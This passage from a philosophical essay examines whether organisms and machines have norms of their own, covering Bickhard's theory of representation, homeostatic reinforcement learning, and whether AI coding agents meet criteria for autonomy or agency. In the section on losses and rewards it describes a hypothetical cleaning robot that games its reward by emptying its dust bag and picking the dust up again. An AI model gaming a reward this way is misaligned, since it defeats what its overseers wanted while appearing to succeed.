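Continuing to swim presupposes that swimming in these surroundings will help the bacterium persist, which in practice means that there is usable food ahead. This presupposition is the content of the representation. The content is not "saccharin," although the bacterium is in contact with saccharin, and it is not strictly "sugar," since any food would do. The presupposition is false because the bacterium spends energy on swimming and gets none back.

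Whether it can detect the error depends on its other sensors:

| Situation | Does swimming on help? | What can the bacterium detect? |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | The concentration is rising |
| Swimming down a sugar gradient | No | The concentration is falling, so it tumbles |
| Swimming up a saccharin gradient with only the receptor | No | The concentration is rising, as it would with sugar |
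| Swimming up a saccharin gradient with an energy sensor as well | No | Its energy is falling, but not why |

With only the receptor, the bacterium can detect that it is going the wrong way but not that it is following the wrong substance. An energy sensor like Aer could make it turn more often when its energy falls, so that it eventually leaves. This would detect the error only crudely, since its energy might also fall for other reasons, such as a lack of oxygen. The bacterium would probably follow saccharin again. Bickhard accepts that a system without learning can respond to failure only by trying again or switching to another activity it already has.

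The bacterium with only the receptor is a problem for Bickhard's argument against Millikan. If it represents food ahead, it can never check that content, which was his complaint about evolutionary history. If it represents only a rising concentration, which it can check, then it makes no error about the saccharin. Bickhard could say that a theory only has to allow for detectable error in some systems. But then content the system cannot check is acceptable in simple cases, and the complaint against Millikan is much weaker.

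Still, his account handles one problem better than the organizational account of function did. A bacterium that spent its life in a gradient of useless attractant would never benefit from its chemotaxis, so it was hard to say what the chemotaxis was for without mentioning the bacterium's ancestors. Bickhard can say that each swim presupposed something false about the bacterium's present surroundings. The drawback is that luck can make the presupposition true. If someone had dropped sugar at the top of the saccharin gradient, swimming toward it would help, and the bacterium would count as correct. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions to a system's stability are a challenge for his view.

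### Whether representation becomes too cheap

Even very simple responses seem to count as representations on this account, which some readers will see as a reason to reject it. The human body sweats when hot and shivers when cold, which helps keep it alive. Sweating cools the body only if the air is dry enough for the sweat to evaporate. By Bickhard's four steps, someone who sweats on a very humid day has falsely represented the air as dry.

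He could reply that this is representation in a minimal sense, and that he isn't attributing beliefs to sweat glands. The frog's choice among several opportunities is a more demanding kind, and an animal's learning from failed choices is more demanding still. That is fair, but it makes the simplest cases less significant. We could describe the sweating just as well by saying it works in dry air and not in humid air.

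The poisoned neuron makes it harder to say where representation begins. Saccharin resembles sugar at the bacterium's receptor much as the poison resembles the neurotransmitter. Yet Bickhard says the neuron makes at most a functional error, not a representational one. Presumably the difference is that the bacterium goes on to act in its environment, while the neuron is part of a larger animal. That would exclude the neuron but not the sweating, which is the whole body's response to its surroundings.

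### Absent objects and numbers

People think about things they aren't interacting with, so the theory may also seem too narrow. Bickhard's answer starts with interactions that are possible only if some condition is met. A person can get a drink from the refrigerator, but has to open the door first. The frog is prepared to flick its tongue if a fly appears, even when there is no fly. Such possibilities can form a large web in which one action makes others available.

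Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, Bickhard uses this web to explain how a child represents a toy block. The child can look at the block, turn it over and look at the back, and each of these actions can lead to the others. These possibilities remain when the child leaves the room or puts the block in a toy box, because the child can go back or open the box. They end if someone burns the block. Representing the absent block means keeping track of these possibilities and how to reach them.

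Bickhard's example for the number three is a system that tries an action three times before giving up. This system has a property involving three but doesn't represent it. A second system that interacts with the first, as the first does with the world, could distinguish systems that stop after three attempts from others, and so represent the property. Further levels could represent more abstract properties.

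The block is the more convincing of Bickhard's two examples. However, people can also think about a dodo, even though nothing they do will lead to one. Bickhard would presumably appeal to interactions with bones, books and other people, but he would still have to explain why the thought is about dodos rather than the books. The example of three shows how a system might represent one small number, which is far from explaining thoughts about infinity. Bickhard says the two examples are only a beginning.

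### Machines that predict and correct themselves

Bickhard has never held that only living things could represent. His 1993 paper *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* says that we understand representation too poorly to build machines that genuinely have it. The podcast Brain Inspired similarly summarized him in 2021 as thinking that the "encoding" view holds AI back.

Bickhard had already outlined a design in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*. One part of the machine interacts with the environment and ends up in state A or state B. If the machine has a certain goal, state A leads it to try one strategy and state B another. The link between A and the first strategy implies that the strategy suits environments that produce A. If the machine doesn't reach its goal, it can detect that this implication was false. Bickhard calls the principles "in-principle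 easy to design and to build," though he expects interesting cases to be complex. He denies that a neural network represents anything for itself just because training has made its activity match categories. This objection doesn't clearly apply to a network that chooses actions and checks their results.

A warehouse robot might predict that a box will rise when pulled with a certain force. If its sensors detect no movement, it pulls harder and raises its estimate of the force needed for similar boxes. (A coding agent that runs tests and revises its work does something comparable.) The robot detects its error more precisely than a bacterium with an energy sensor would, and unlike the bacterium, it does better next time.

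But the robot's own persistence doesn't depend on lifting the box. Conversely, a system can fail to detect an error that does threaten its persistence. A flame goes out when the wax is gone without detecting the lack of wax, and a bacterium with only a sugar receptor could starve while following saccharin.

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard argues that representation requires more than detection. Norms borrowed from a designer or user, such as the function of a word-processing program, "will not suffice," he says, because the designer's or user's own norms remain unexplained. He also holds that only embodied systems can give rise to representation. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on his account of error and make a similar distinction: a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the norms for their persistence have different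 origins.

The dependence argument applies here too. The robot would run just as well if it repeated attempts that fail to lift the box and abandoned those that succeed, but a bacterium with a reversed response to sugar would tend to starve.

The robot's prediction can still be false, because the robot anticipated one sensor reading and got another, regardless of what anyone wanted. Bickhard might say that these readings are about the height of a box only for the engineer. But the robot can compare the readings without knowing what they are about, and Bickhard answered the sceptic by appealing to this kind of internal comparison. It seems more plausible that a machine can detect a false anticipation without having its own norm for success.

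Bickhard's weaker notion of self-maintenance might even allow such a machine to have norms of its own. Suppose the robot returns to a charger whenever its battery is low. Its electrical activity is far from equilibrium and would stop without recharging. The robot keeps that activity going by switching between work and charging. An uncharged robot stays intact, but a candle also stays intact after someone blows it out, and Bickhard still counts the flame as self-maintenant.

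Bickhard could reply that a bacterium also maintains the structures that do its switching, while people maintain the robot's. This difference is real, but if recursive self-maintenance requires a system to maintain its own switching structures, then producing or repairing one's own parts matters, despite what he says about components. If it doesn't, a robot that recharges itself could meet his conditions even though people built it and replace every part that wears out.

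## Norms of a system's own and norms set by a designer

By Bickhard's standard, a robot that recharges itself might have norms of its own even though people built it. One objection is that the robot's norms belong to its makers, because they decided what it should do. The dependence argument relies on a similar assumption, that a system serves someone else's norms if it doesn't maintain itself. In this debate, a norm is intrinsic if it arises from a system's own organization, and imposed if a designer or user sets it.

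A thermostat seems to be the clearest case of an imposed norm. The manufacturer built it to compare the room's temperature with a setting, and a tenant chose the setting, say 20 degrees. If the boiler breaks and the room falls to 12 degrees, the tenant is cold, but the thermostat works just as well as before. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that the single overriding concern of humans and thermostats alike is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, reply that the thermostat's agenda comes from its designer, so its "concern" is only a metaphor.

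Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, make a similar point about robots and software agents in general. People program these systems directly or shape them through artificial evolution, and an outside observer decides whether their behaviour counts as successful.

### Origin, upkeep and cost

Suppose the tenant who set the thermostat to 20 degrees moves out, and the next tenant never touches the dial. The former tenant's norm stays in force because nobody changes it. If the heating fails, the new tenant is the one who gets cold.

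We can therefore ask where a norm came from, what maintains it now, and who bears the consequences of failing to meet it. People who say that a machine's norms belong to its maker are usually thinking about where the norms came from. The dependence argument is mostly about who bears the consequences of failure.

A system can be harmed by failing to meet a norm without that norm being its own. If guards force a prisoner to dig a ditch and will shoot him if he stops, he has a lot at stake in digging, but the ditch is still the guards' goal. An engineer could put a thermostat in a similar position by adding a fuse that destroys its circuit when the room falls below 15 degrees. But anyone could remove the fuse, and the thermostat would work better than before, whereas a cell can't exist without needing energy. This suggests that a norm is intrinsic only if the harm from failing to meet it follows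 from the processes that make up the system, rather than from something that somebody has added.

### Losses, rewards and instructions

Developers and users set norms for AI models in several ways. A training loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are, for example by how little probability the model gave to the word that came next. A reward function scores actions or their results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. When training uses human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second model often learns to predict their preferences and supply the scores. A developer may also write a statement of values and train the model on it or put it in the context. A user's instruction goes into the context.

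| Norm | Where it came from | What keeps it in force | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The developer, who also chose the training text | The training program, until training ends | Mainly the developer, who has paid for a poor model |
| Reward function | The developer | The training program, until training ends | The developer, and later the users |
| Human feedback | The people who compared the answers, and the guidelines they followed | The scores during training, then the habits of response stored in the weights | Users who get bad answers, and the developer if they leave |
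| Written values | The developer | The weights, the context or both | People affected by what the model does, and the developer |
| User's instruction | The user | The text in the context, while it remains there | The user |

The training program changes a model's weights when the model does badly, sometimes by a large amount, but this doesn't show that the model is harmed. A model with a high loss runs as well as one with a low loss, in the sense that it does the same calculations and is no closer to stopping. Changing the weights could still harm the model if it disrupted some organization that the model was maintaining, but we would first need evidence of such an organization, and the weight changes don't provide it.

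A machine's norms don't always belong to its maker, and some may not belong to anyone. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for every gram of dust it picks up, and the robot learns to empty its dust bag onto the floor and pick the dust up again. This earns a high reward, but nobody wants the robot to do it. The company set the standard that shaped the robot's behaviour, but that standard no longer matches anything the company wants. It isn't the robot's own standard either, because the robot gets nothing from the dust.

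### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides in advance which outcomes earn reward. An animal has no such designer, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that its reward comes from its bodily needs.

They describe the animal's internal state by a list of variables, such as blood glucose and body temperature. Each variable h has a set point h*, which is its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the whole state is from its set points:

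D = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum runs over all the variables, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward r for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

If the earlier creature, which can store 50 units of energy and dies at 20, has a set point of 40 and n = m = 1, its drive is the distance between its energy store and 40. When the store is at 25, the drive is 15. A meal of 10 units brings the store to 35 and the drive to 5, so the reward is 10. When the store is already at 38, the same meal takes it to 48 and raises the drive from 2 to 8. The reward is then −6, which makes the meal a punishment.

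Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. A meal that takes the store from 25 to 35 then gives a reward of 15² − 5² = 200, while one that takes it from 30 to 40 gives 100. With n = m = 1, both meals give a reward of 10.

They also prove that an animal that maximizes its reward keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where a path starts and ends. With n = m = 1 again, suppose the creature at 25 can eat enough to go straight to 40 and stay there, for a reward of 15. Or it can let its store fall to 21, for a reward of −4, and then eat enough to reach 40, for a reward of 19. Both paths total 15, even though the second nearly kills the creature. If rewards one step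 later count for 90 percent as much, the direct path is still worth 15, but the detour is worth −4 + 0.9 × 19 = 13.1.

The theory can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature shrank. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in response to the signal. Simulated animals that could choose between a warming response and doing nothing learned to do the same, because the response kept them closer to their set point.

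### Whether a chosen set point can be intrinsic

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents drive reduction as a biologically sound definition of reward. But when engineers use the same formula in a machine, they have to choose the variables, set points and exponents. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the formula for artificial agents, argues that these parameters are "not arbitrarily defined" because they are fundamental to the agent's viability.

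This is a good answer for an animal, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The creature dies at 20 units, yet the definitions of drive and reward don't include that number. If its set point were 15, a meal that took the store from 25 to 35 would increase its drive from 10 to 20. The creature would learn to avoid food and would die before reaching its "ideal" state. Whether a set point is good for the creature therefore depends on what its body needs, which the formula leaves out. Keramati and Gutkin similarly acknowledge that an animal estimates a food's benefits partly from its taste, and that mistaken estimates can lead to overeating.

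One way to tell whether a machine has a comparable need is to imagine deleting the variable that represents it. An animal that lost all sense of hunger would still starve without food. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that are supposed to encode its hunger and thirst. If these are only numbers in a program, deleting them removes the "needs" as well, and the robot carries on. By contrast, a robot that monitors its battery would still run down if it stopped monitoring the charge, so its need for electricity doesn't depend on the designer having chosen to represent it. But it needs electricity only to stay active, because it remains intact when the battery is empty.

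Homeostatic reinforcement learning can therefore connect a machine's reward to a real need, but it can't create the need. It also makes the origin of the set point less important than it first seemed. If a designer picks a charge level that keeps a robot running, the battery's limits are still just as real.

### The interoceptive machine framework

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) goes further by proposing a machine with several internal variables that affect everything it does. It suggests that AI systems should use interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, to track such things as energy, heat, mechanical strain and their own uncertainty. A homeostatic part keeps these variables within acceptable ranges, an "allostatic" part predicts future threats to them, and an "enactive" part explores the environment to learn more about it and about the machine itself.

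In the homeostatic part, the machine pays a cost when a variable leaves its range. The total reward is

r = r(task) − λc,

where r(task) is the reward for the task, c is the internal cost, and λ sets how much the internal cost matters. Suppose a robot earns 10 for lifting a heavy box, but this heats its motor 10 degrees above the acceptable range, for an internal cost of 10. If λ is 0.5, lifting the box earns 5 overall, so it is better than doing nothing. If λ is 2, it earns −10, and the robot does better to leave the box alone. Whoever chooses λ decides how much wear on the motor a box is worth.

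Candia-Rivera says that subtracting the internal cost may keep task success from making up for severe internal instability. The formula alone does not ensure this, since at λ = 2 a reward of 30 for the box would outweigh the overheating. The full design addresses the problem with hard limits that take priority over exploration. It also adjusts the weight of each part as conditions change, so that safety counts for more when the machine is close to its limits.

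Candia-Rivera's framework is a proposal with suggested tests, such as removing one of its three parts at a time to see whether they work better together than separately. These tests would show whether internal regulation makes machines more stable and adaptable, but not whose norms the machines follow. Candia-Rivera recognizes that the objectives of current embodied AI are "externally imposed by design" and uses "meaning" only in an operational sense. Readers who think autonomy requires metabolism can treat the framework as an engineering analogy, while those who think it consists in self-regulation can treat the framework as a design for autonomy.

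This neutrality is reasonable for engineering, but the three questions give a more definite result. The designer sets the ranges, and in some machines part of the harm from leaving them falls on the machine itself. The main weakness is in how the norms are enforced. The program protects the motor from overheating, but nothing in the framework requires the machine to maintain the program or the computer that runs it. Froese and Ziemke point out that ordinary homeostasis has this limitation, since it protects certain variables but leaves the protecting mechanism exposed to damage. A cell, by contrast, also rebuilds the proteins that regulate it.

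### What Froese and Ziemke ask of a machine

Froese and Ziemke think that adding a "value system" to a robot only makes the connection between its sensors and motors more complicated. They set two requirements instead. A system needs constitutive autonomy to have purposes of its own, and it also needs adaptivity for things in its environment to matter to it in different degrees. As principles for building machines, these become:

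1. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
2. The system must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint.

Engineers can study the second principle by itself, using limits they impose. Di Paolo's robots with inverted vision are an example. But Froese and Ziemke argue that imposed limits do not give a robot a perspective of its own. They consider an imaginary robot, from a paper by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that must keep moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on the left half, crossing the middle would count as a failure but would make no difference to the robot.

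This is convincing for the line down the middle. But the edge of the table raises the same problem as the staircase did for the robot vacuum cleaner, and the example of the line doesn't help solve it.

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. An engineer would have to design an environment in which an agent forms itself, without directly influencing the agent at all. Froese and Ziemke think this rules out both direct design and artificial evolution, because an evolutionary program starts with individuals that a designer has at least roughly specified.

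This is hard to reconcile with their claim that we can tell whether a system is autopoietic from what kind of system it is, regardless of where it came from. If that is right, a machine that produced itself in the right way would be autopoietic even if an engineer had specified every part of its first version. The ban on direct design makes more sense as a prediction that direct design won't work than as part of what autonomy is.

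Moreno and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that a designed system can be autonomous. A system whose actions do not change its identity isn't autonomous, and one whose actions do change it is no longer simply the result of its design. But the second case still allows an engineer to start an autonomous system, as long as the system goes on to remake itself.

### Engineered bacteria and a cell built from scratch

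Engineered organisms are a direct test of whether design prevents a norm from being intrinsic. Suppose engineers who want to clean up a river give a bacterium new genes that let it detect a pollutant, swim toward it and digest it. The bacterium then uses the pollutant to rebuild itself, including its new receptor, so finding the pollutant is good for the bacterium regardless of what the engineers wanted.

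Suppose the engineers add the receptor but not the ability to digest the pollutant, so the bacteria gather around it and mark its location. Swimming there helps the engineers but wastes the bacteria's energy. Both versions got their receptor from the same laboratory for the same general purpose, but only in the first does success help the bacterium. Bacteria that make human insulin are a real example of the second kind. They use energy and amino acids to make a hormone that is useful to people with diabetes but not to the bacteria. An organism can therefore have its own norms and also serve imposed ones.

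A cell built from scratch would be a harder case for anyone who thinks origin matters. Moreno and colleagues describe two relevant lines of research. Some biologists simplify existing cells to find the smallest set of genes that can support life, while others try to assemble self-maintaining or reproducing systems from basic molecules. Suppose the second group made a cell identical to *E. coli*, molecule for molecule. People would have chosen every part of it, including its attraction to serine. Yet it would starve without food and rebuild itself when fed, as the natural cell does. If the natural cell has norms of its own because of how it maintains itself, the artificial one must have them too.

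The evolutionary account of function would imply that this is false, as it did for the lion that suddenly came into existence. But a defender of the dependence argument can't appeal to history in this way.

### Values taught to a child

Children get many of their values from other people. When a parent teaches a young child not to lie, the norm may at first stay in force mainly because the parent praises honesty and punishes lying. The child suffers the consequences of lying, but the parent imposes them, as the guards did with the prisoner.

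Years later, the child may tell the truth even when nobody would find out about a lie. The norm came from the parent and its content may be the same, but the child now maintains it through habits, friendships and a sense of what kind of person to be. A lie might damage a friendship or leave the child ashamed. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a social norm can become someone's own in this way.

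Training from human feedback resembles the early part of a child's learning to be honest. People reward some answers and not others, and afterwards the model tends to give the rewarded kind even when no one is scoring it. If no longer needing the teacher were enough to make a norm one's own, a trained model would already qualify. But a child's honest acts can also strengthen the habit and the friendships that support honesty, and repeated lying can weaken them. A model's answers don't change its weights, so answering honestly does nothing to preserve its tendency to do so.

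This comparison shouldn't rely on the child being free to reject the norm. Many children never seriously question what their parents taught them about lying, and it would be strange to conclude that honesty isn't one of their values.

### Evolution as a designer

Natural selection gave *E. coli* its attraction to serine and people their fear of heights. If a norm belongs to whatever produced it, organisms, like designed systems, may have no norms of their own. Daniel Dennett makes a similar argument about intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Nanay (2006) quotes his claim that our intentionality is "highly derived," in just the way that a robot's is. Dennett thinks evolution gave us ours, as we give robots theirs.

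One reply is that an organism's norms can't belong to evolution, because evolution doesn't want anything, whereas a robot's norms can belong to its engineers, who do. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the organism's norms are its own. If a robot's engineer died and everyone forgot what the robot was for, the robot wouldn't acquire norms of its own just because its norms no longer belonged to anyone else.

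A better reply is that a norm's origin doesn't matter if the system's organization now sustains the norm. Organisms sustain many of the norms that evolution gave them, and some people sustain norms that evolution would not favour. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy leaves no descendants, but this doesn't mean that he has failed by his own standards. The reply also applies to the engineered bacterium, the cell built from scratch and the honest child.

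### What this concedes to machines

Anyone who accepts this reply must give up the objection that a machine's norms can't be its own because someone designed them. Defenders of the dependence argument can still exclude most machines, but only by looking at what sustains the norms and what happens when the machines fail.

Defenders also need a demanding account of what it takes for a system to sustain a norm. A thermostat's dial keeps the setting at 20 degrees, and a model's weights keep its tendency to give certain answers. If storing a norm were enough to sustain it, the thermostat would have norms of its own. Defenders can require that meeting the norm help maintain the system that follows it. This requirement includes the bacterium that eats the pollutant and excludes the thermostat.

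But a machine could at least partly meet this requirement. Suppose engineers give a robot the goal of delivering parcels to the right houses. It earns a fee for each correct delivery, and software spends the money on electricity and repairs. Correct deliveries then help to maintain the robot, because if it keeps going to the wrong houses, it earns too little to replace its worn wheels and eventually stops working.

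Defenders could object that a repair shop makes and fits the robot's wheels, whereas an organism builds its own tissue even when others provide its food. This distinction is reasonable, but it excludes the robot because of who makes its parts rather than who set its goals.

Suppose a factory of robots made all of its own parts, and those parts wore out unless the factory kept working. It would have constitutive autonomy, even if engineers had designed the whole thing, and its norms for repairing robots and finding raw materials would be its own. If the engineers also had it make toys for them, the norms for making toys would be the engineers', as with the bacteria that make insulin.

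## Whether the action loops of AI agents are interactive autonomy

People use AI agents that run commands, read the results and correct their work for hours at a time. Whether this is interactive autonomy depends partly on what "the agent" refers to, because it could be any of several systems that persist for different reasons.

### Which system is the agent

| Candidate | What maintains it | Do its own actions contribute? |
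|---|---|---|
| The weights | The provider's staff and storage, which may hold many copies | Not in ordinary use, because using a model leaves its weights unchanged |
| One running process | The harness, the computers and their power supply | A little, since each tool request leads to another round of the loop |
| The process with its memory files and tools | The same, plus the file system and the user who keeps the files | Partly, since the agent writes notes that later sessions load |
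| The whole service, including the company | Customers, investors, staff and suppliers | Yes, since customers pay for the agent's work and the company spends the money on servers and new models |

The weights are the least likely candidate, because they would last for years on a disk without observing or doing anything.

An AI agent's running process acts, and its tool requests keep it going, because the loop stops when the model sends a message without a tool request. But this isn't much like a cell's self-maintenance. The user wants the process to finish, and an agent that requested tools just to keep the loop running would be faulty. Someone can also stop the process halfway, save the transcript and resume a week later with nothing lost.

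Memory files make the candidate for autonomy last longer. If an agent writes a note today about how to run a project's tests, it will work differently tomorrow because of the note. If we count the notes as part of the agent, its actions help make it what it is, though the user can edit or delete the notes at any time.

The company is the only candidate that clearly pays for its own upkeep, at least once it no longer depends on investors. McGann allowed that some institutions might be agents, and an AI company could be one. But then the agent would be the company, and the model would be one of its parts. On the organizational account of function, the model could have a function in the company as a heart does in a body, since it helps maintain the organization that maintains it. Having such a function wouldn't make the model an agent, just as it doesn't make a heart one.

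Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text that the model is processing, the model that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the model is processing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of difficulty is general. They use the properties of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed to argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame.

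The idea that we can choose where to draw a system's boundary seems more plausible for AI agents than for bacteria. A bacterium continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which gives us a reason to draw its boundary there. Nothing comparable separates a coding agent from its notes, its tools or the provider's servers. But even if we can choose the boundary, we have to use the same one throughout. It would be a mistake to credit "the AI" with both the flexible behaviour of the running process and the self-maintenance of the company that runs it.

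### What Barandiaran and Almendros find missing

In a paper revised in 2026, Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the three conditions of the 2009 account. They find that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the interactional asymmetry condition.

According to them, a language model fails the individuality condition because people make it, keep it running and arrange its environment. Its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it isn't precarious, it doesn't set its own goals, and the loss function that shaped it plays no part in its operation.

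Whether these agents meet the asymmetry condition is less clear. A bare model only responds to prompts and keeps no internal state between them. But its outputs become part of its next input, and engineers can add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a carefully designed system of this kind can partly overcome the model's reactivity. In a coding session, the transcript is a changing state. The agent can also alter the conditions of its coupling with its environment, for example by installing a program that gives it a new kind of test result. This seems enough for asymmetry if the candidate for autonomy is the process with its tools, but not if it is the model's weights.

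Some of their supporting claims are about performance, and newer agents have made these out of date. They say language models never realize they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, and score far behind people on tests of agents. But a coding agent in 2026 runs the tests, finds that its change has broken something and repairs it without a new message from the user. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, repeatedly evaluates its intermediate results and overall approach, and changes strategy if the approach isn't working. On many software tasks, agents no longer lag far behind people.

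Self-correction makes a large difference over a long task. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a machine making a cake with 98 percent accuracy that still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If the machine catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.2 percent of steps stay wrong, and the chance of finishing with all 50 right rises to about 90 percent.

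None of this affects the organizational reasons. An agent that corrects every mistake on a month-long project still doesn't make or maintain the computers it runs on. Barandiaran and Almendros regarded it as an open empirical question whether such systems could at least operate *as if* they were agents. But they also offered the models' failure to notice errors as evidence that the models lack norms of their own, and that evidence no longer holds. Their conclusion could still be true, because an agent can detect that a test has failed even if passing the test matters only to the user.

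They also explain why language models seem purposeful. People with purposes wrote the training text, so the output has a purposeful structure, and further training keeps it within limits that make sense to people. This is a good explanation of a model that has only learned to predict text, but it explains less about one that developers have also rewarded for making tests pass, because this training favours whatever passes the tests, whether or not a person would have written it.

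### Regulation with nothing underneath

If the dependence argument is correct, an AI agent's action loop is not interactive autonomy. The agent controls its exchanges with its environment, but this control serves no self-producing organization of its own, so the agent regulates on the user's behalf. This follows directly if the agent is identified with the weights or the running process. The company is different because it arguably does maintain itself. If it does, the action loop rests on constitutive autonomy, but the interactive autonomy belongs to the company, which uses the loop to deal with its customers.

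An AI agent's action loop counts as interactive autonomy on the behavioural reading that Froese and colleagues describe, which requires only stable or flexible interaction. For example, if someone renames a file while a coding agent is working on it, the agent would probably search for the new name and carry on, whereas a fixed script would fail with an error.

These two answers are compatible, because the behavioural answer is about whether the agent controls its interactions and the other is about whether that control is its own. The behavioural answer helps people decide how closely to supervise an agent, but it doesn't show whose norms the agent follows.

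### Patterns that renew themselves in the loop

Barandiaran's work on habits suggests that a pattern of activity in the loop might be able to maintain itself, even though the agent makes none of its hardware. The 2009 definition might count such a pattern as autonomous, since it didn't require an autonomous network to be chemical.

Suppose a coding agent writes a note in its memory file to check the formatting before saving any change. In the next session, the agent reads the note, checks the formatting, and writes the same advice again when it updates its notes. The note and the practice then sustain each other. The note is also slightly precarious. Because Claude Code loads only the first part of the agent's notes, newer entries could push an old one past the limit, and it would then stop affecting new sessions unless the agent wrote it again.

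The note resembles the nodes in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, but a single self-renewing note is no more an agent than a trail in a field. A stronger case would need several practices that sustained one another and an agent that changed its behaviour in ways that protected them.

Experimenters could test for this by deleting one note and seeing whether the others led the agent to restore it. They would have to rule out that the agent was just following a user's instruction to keep its notes complete. They could also swap the notes of two agents that used the same model. If each agent took on the other's way of working, the pattern would belong to the notes and the loop rather than to the weights. Positive results in both tests would give this answer some support, although the notes would be as easy to save and restore as the robot's nodes.

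### Agency as learned goal pursuit

Other philosophers think agency doesn't require any form of self-maintenance. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that agency depends on how a system learned to do what it does.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Dretske counts a bird's pecking as an action if the bird has an internal state correlated with red pellets and learns to peck when it is in that state because pecking then gets it food. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into categories, also meets Dretske's conditions, because its training links an internal pattern correlated with pandas to the answer "panda." But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training supplies the right answer each time.

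A reinforcement learning system is in a different position. It receives a score instead of the right answer, and its output affects what it faces next, so it has to learn to do things that pay off only later. One method updates its estimate of an action's value using the quantity

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

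For example, suppose a coding system gets a reward of 10 for fixing a bug and none for reading the error log, but can find the right fix only after reading the log. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update replaces the old estimate with the new one. When the system first fixes the bug, the value of the fix rises to 10. The next time it reads the log, the quantity is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of reading the log rises to 9, although reading it has never been directly rewarded. If a quick cosmetic change gets a reward of 1 and leads to no further reward, the system will come to prefer reading the log.

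Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and has this sensitivity. The exact method doesn't matter, so a system that simply records how much reward followed each action and favours the actions with the highest average reward would also qualify.

This history is also supposed to explain the system's norms. Butlin compares learning from feedback to natural selection, which gives the heart its function on the leading account. When learning preserves actions because they contributed to later reward, the whole system acquires a goal, and its actions can succeed or fail by that standard. The system doesn't need to have anything at stake now. Butlin even counts a system that engineers have "frozen" after training, since its outputs still result from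 the right kind of learning.

On Butlin's account, the cleaning robot that learned to empty its dust bag and collect the dust again is pursuing its own goal, because its training selected the behaviour for the reward it brought. Someone who accepts the dependence argument will reply that this explains only why the robot behaves this way, not why success is good for the robot. Butlin sets the 2009 account aside as more specifically biological but doesn't argue against it.

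### Which language models learned in the right way

Butlin denies that GPT-3 is an agent. In training, it predicted the next word of an existing text, so its predictions had no effect on what came next. When people use it, its words become part of its next input, but it never learned to exploit this.

By contrast, *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another, newer Z.ai model, describes reinforcement learning methods that let the model learn from varied interactions over many steps. If training reinforces an early tool call because it led to a later reward, the model seems to meet Butlin's condition.

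A chatbot scored separately on each answer is harder to classify. Butlin excludes systems that choose among several options for an immediate reward, like a gambler picking a slot machine, because the choice doesn't affect the next situation. The chatbot resembles the gambler if its output is the whole answer, but if each word is an output, earlier words affect what the chatbot faces next, and training may favour words that set up a good ending. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which suggests counting the whole answer as the output, but for a chatbot the choice seems somewhat arbitrary.

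The emphasis on history leads Butlin to say that a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learning agent is not itself an agent, even if it behaves identically. Developers already train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, as DeepSeek did using a large model's written reasoning. On Butlin's view, two coding systems could therefore fix the same bug by the same steps, yet only one would be an agent.

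The self-maintenance view has a similar consequence, since under it a robot could move exactly as a bacterium does and still not be acting. But the two views classify cases differently. On Butlin's account, a coding agent with the right training is an agent, but *E. coli* apparently isn't, because it adjusts to recent concentrations without learning which actions lead to later rewards. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, *E. coli* is an agent and the coding agent isn't.

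*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it took different actions. This criterion does not depend on the agent's history, and it allows for both natural and artificial agents. A coding agent that compares two possible repairs before choosing one seems to have this ability, while a bacterium seems not to. A copied model could have it too, so the proposal avoids the odd result about the two coding agents.

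### Agency in five dimensions

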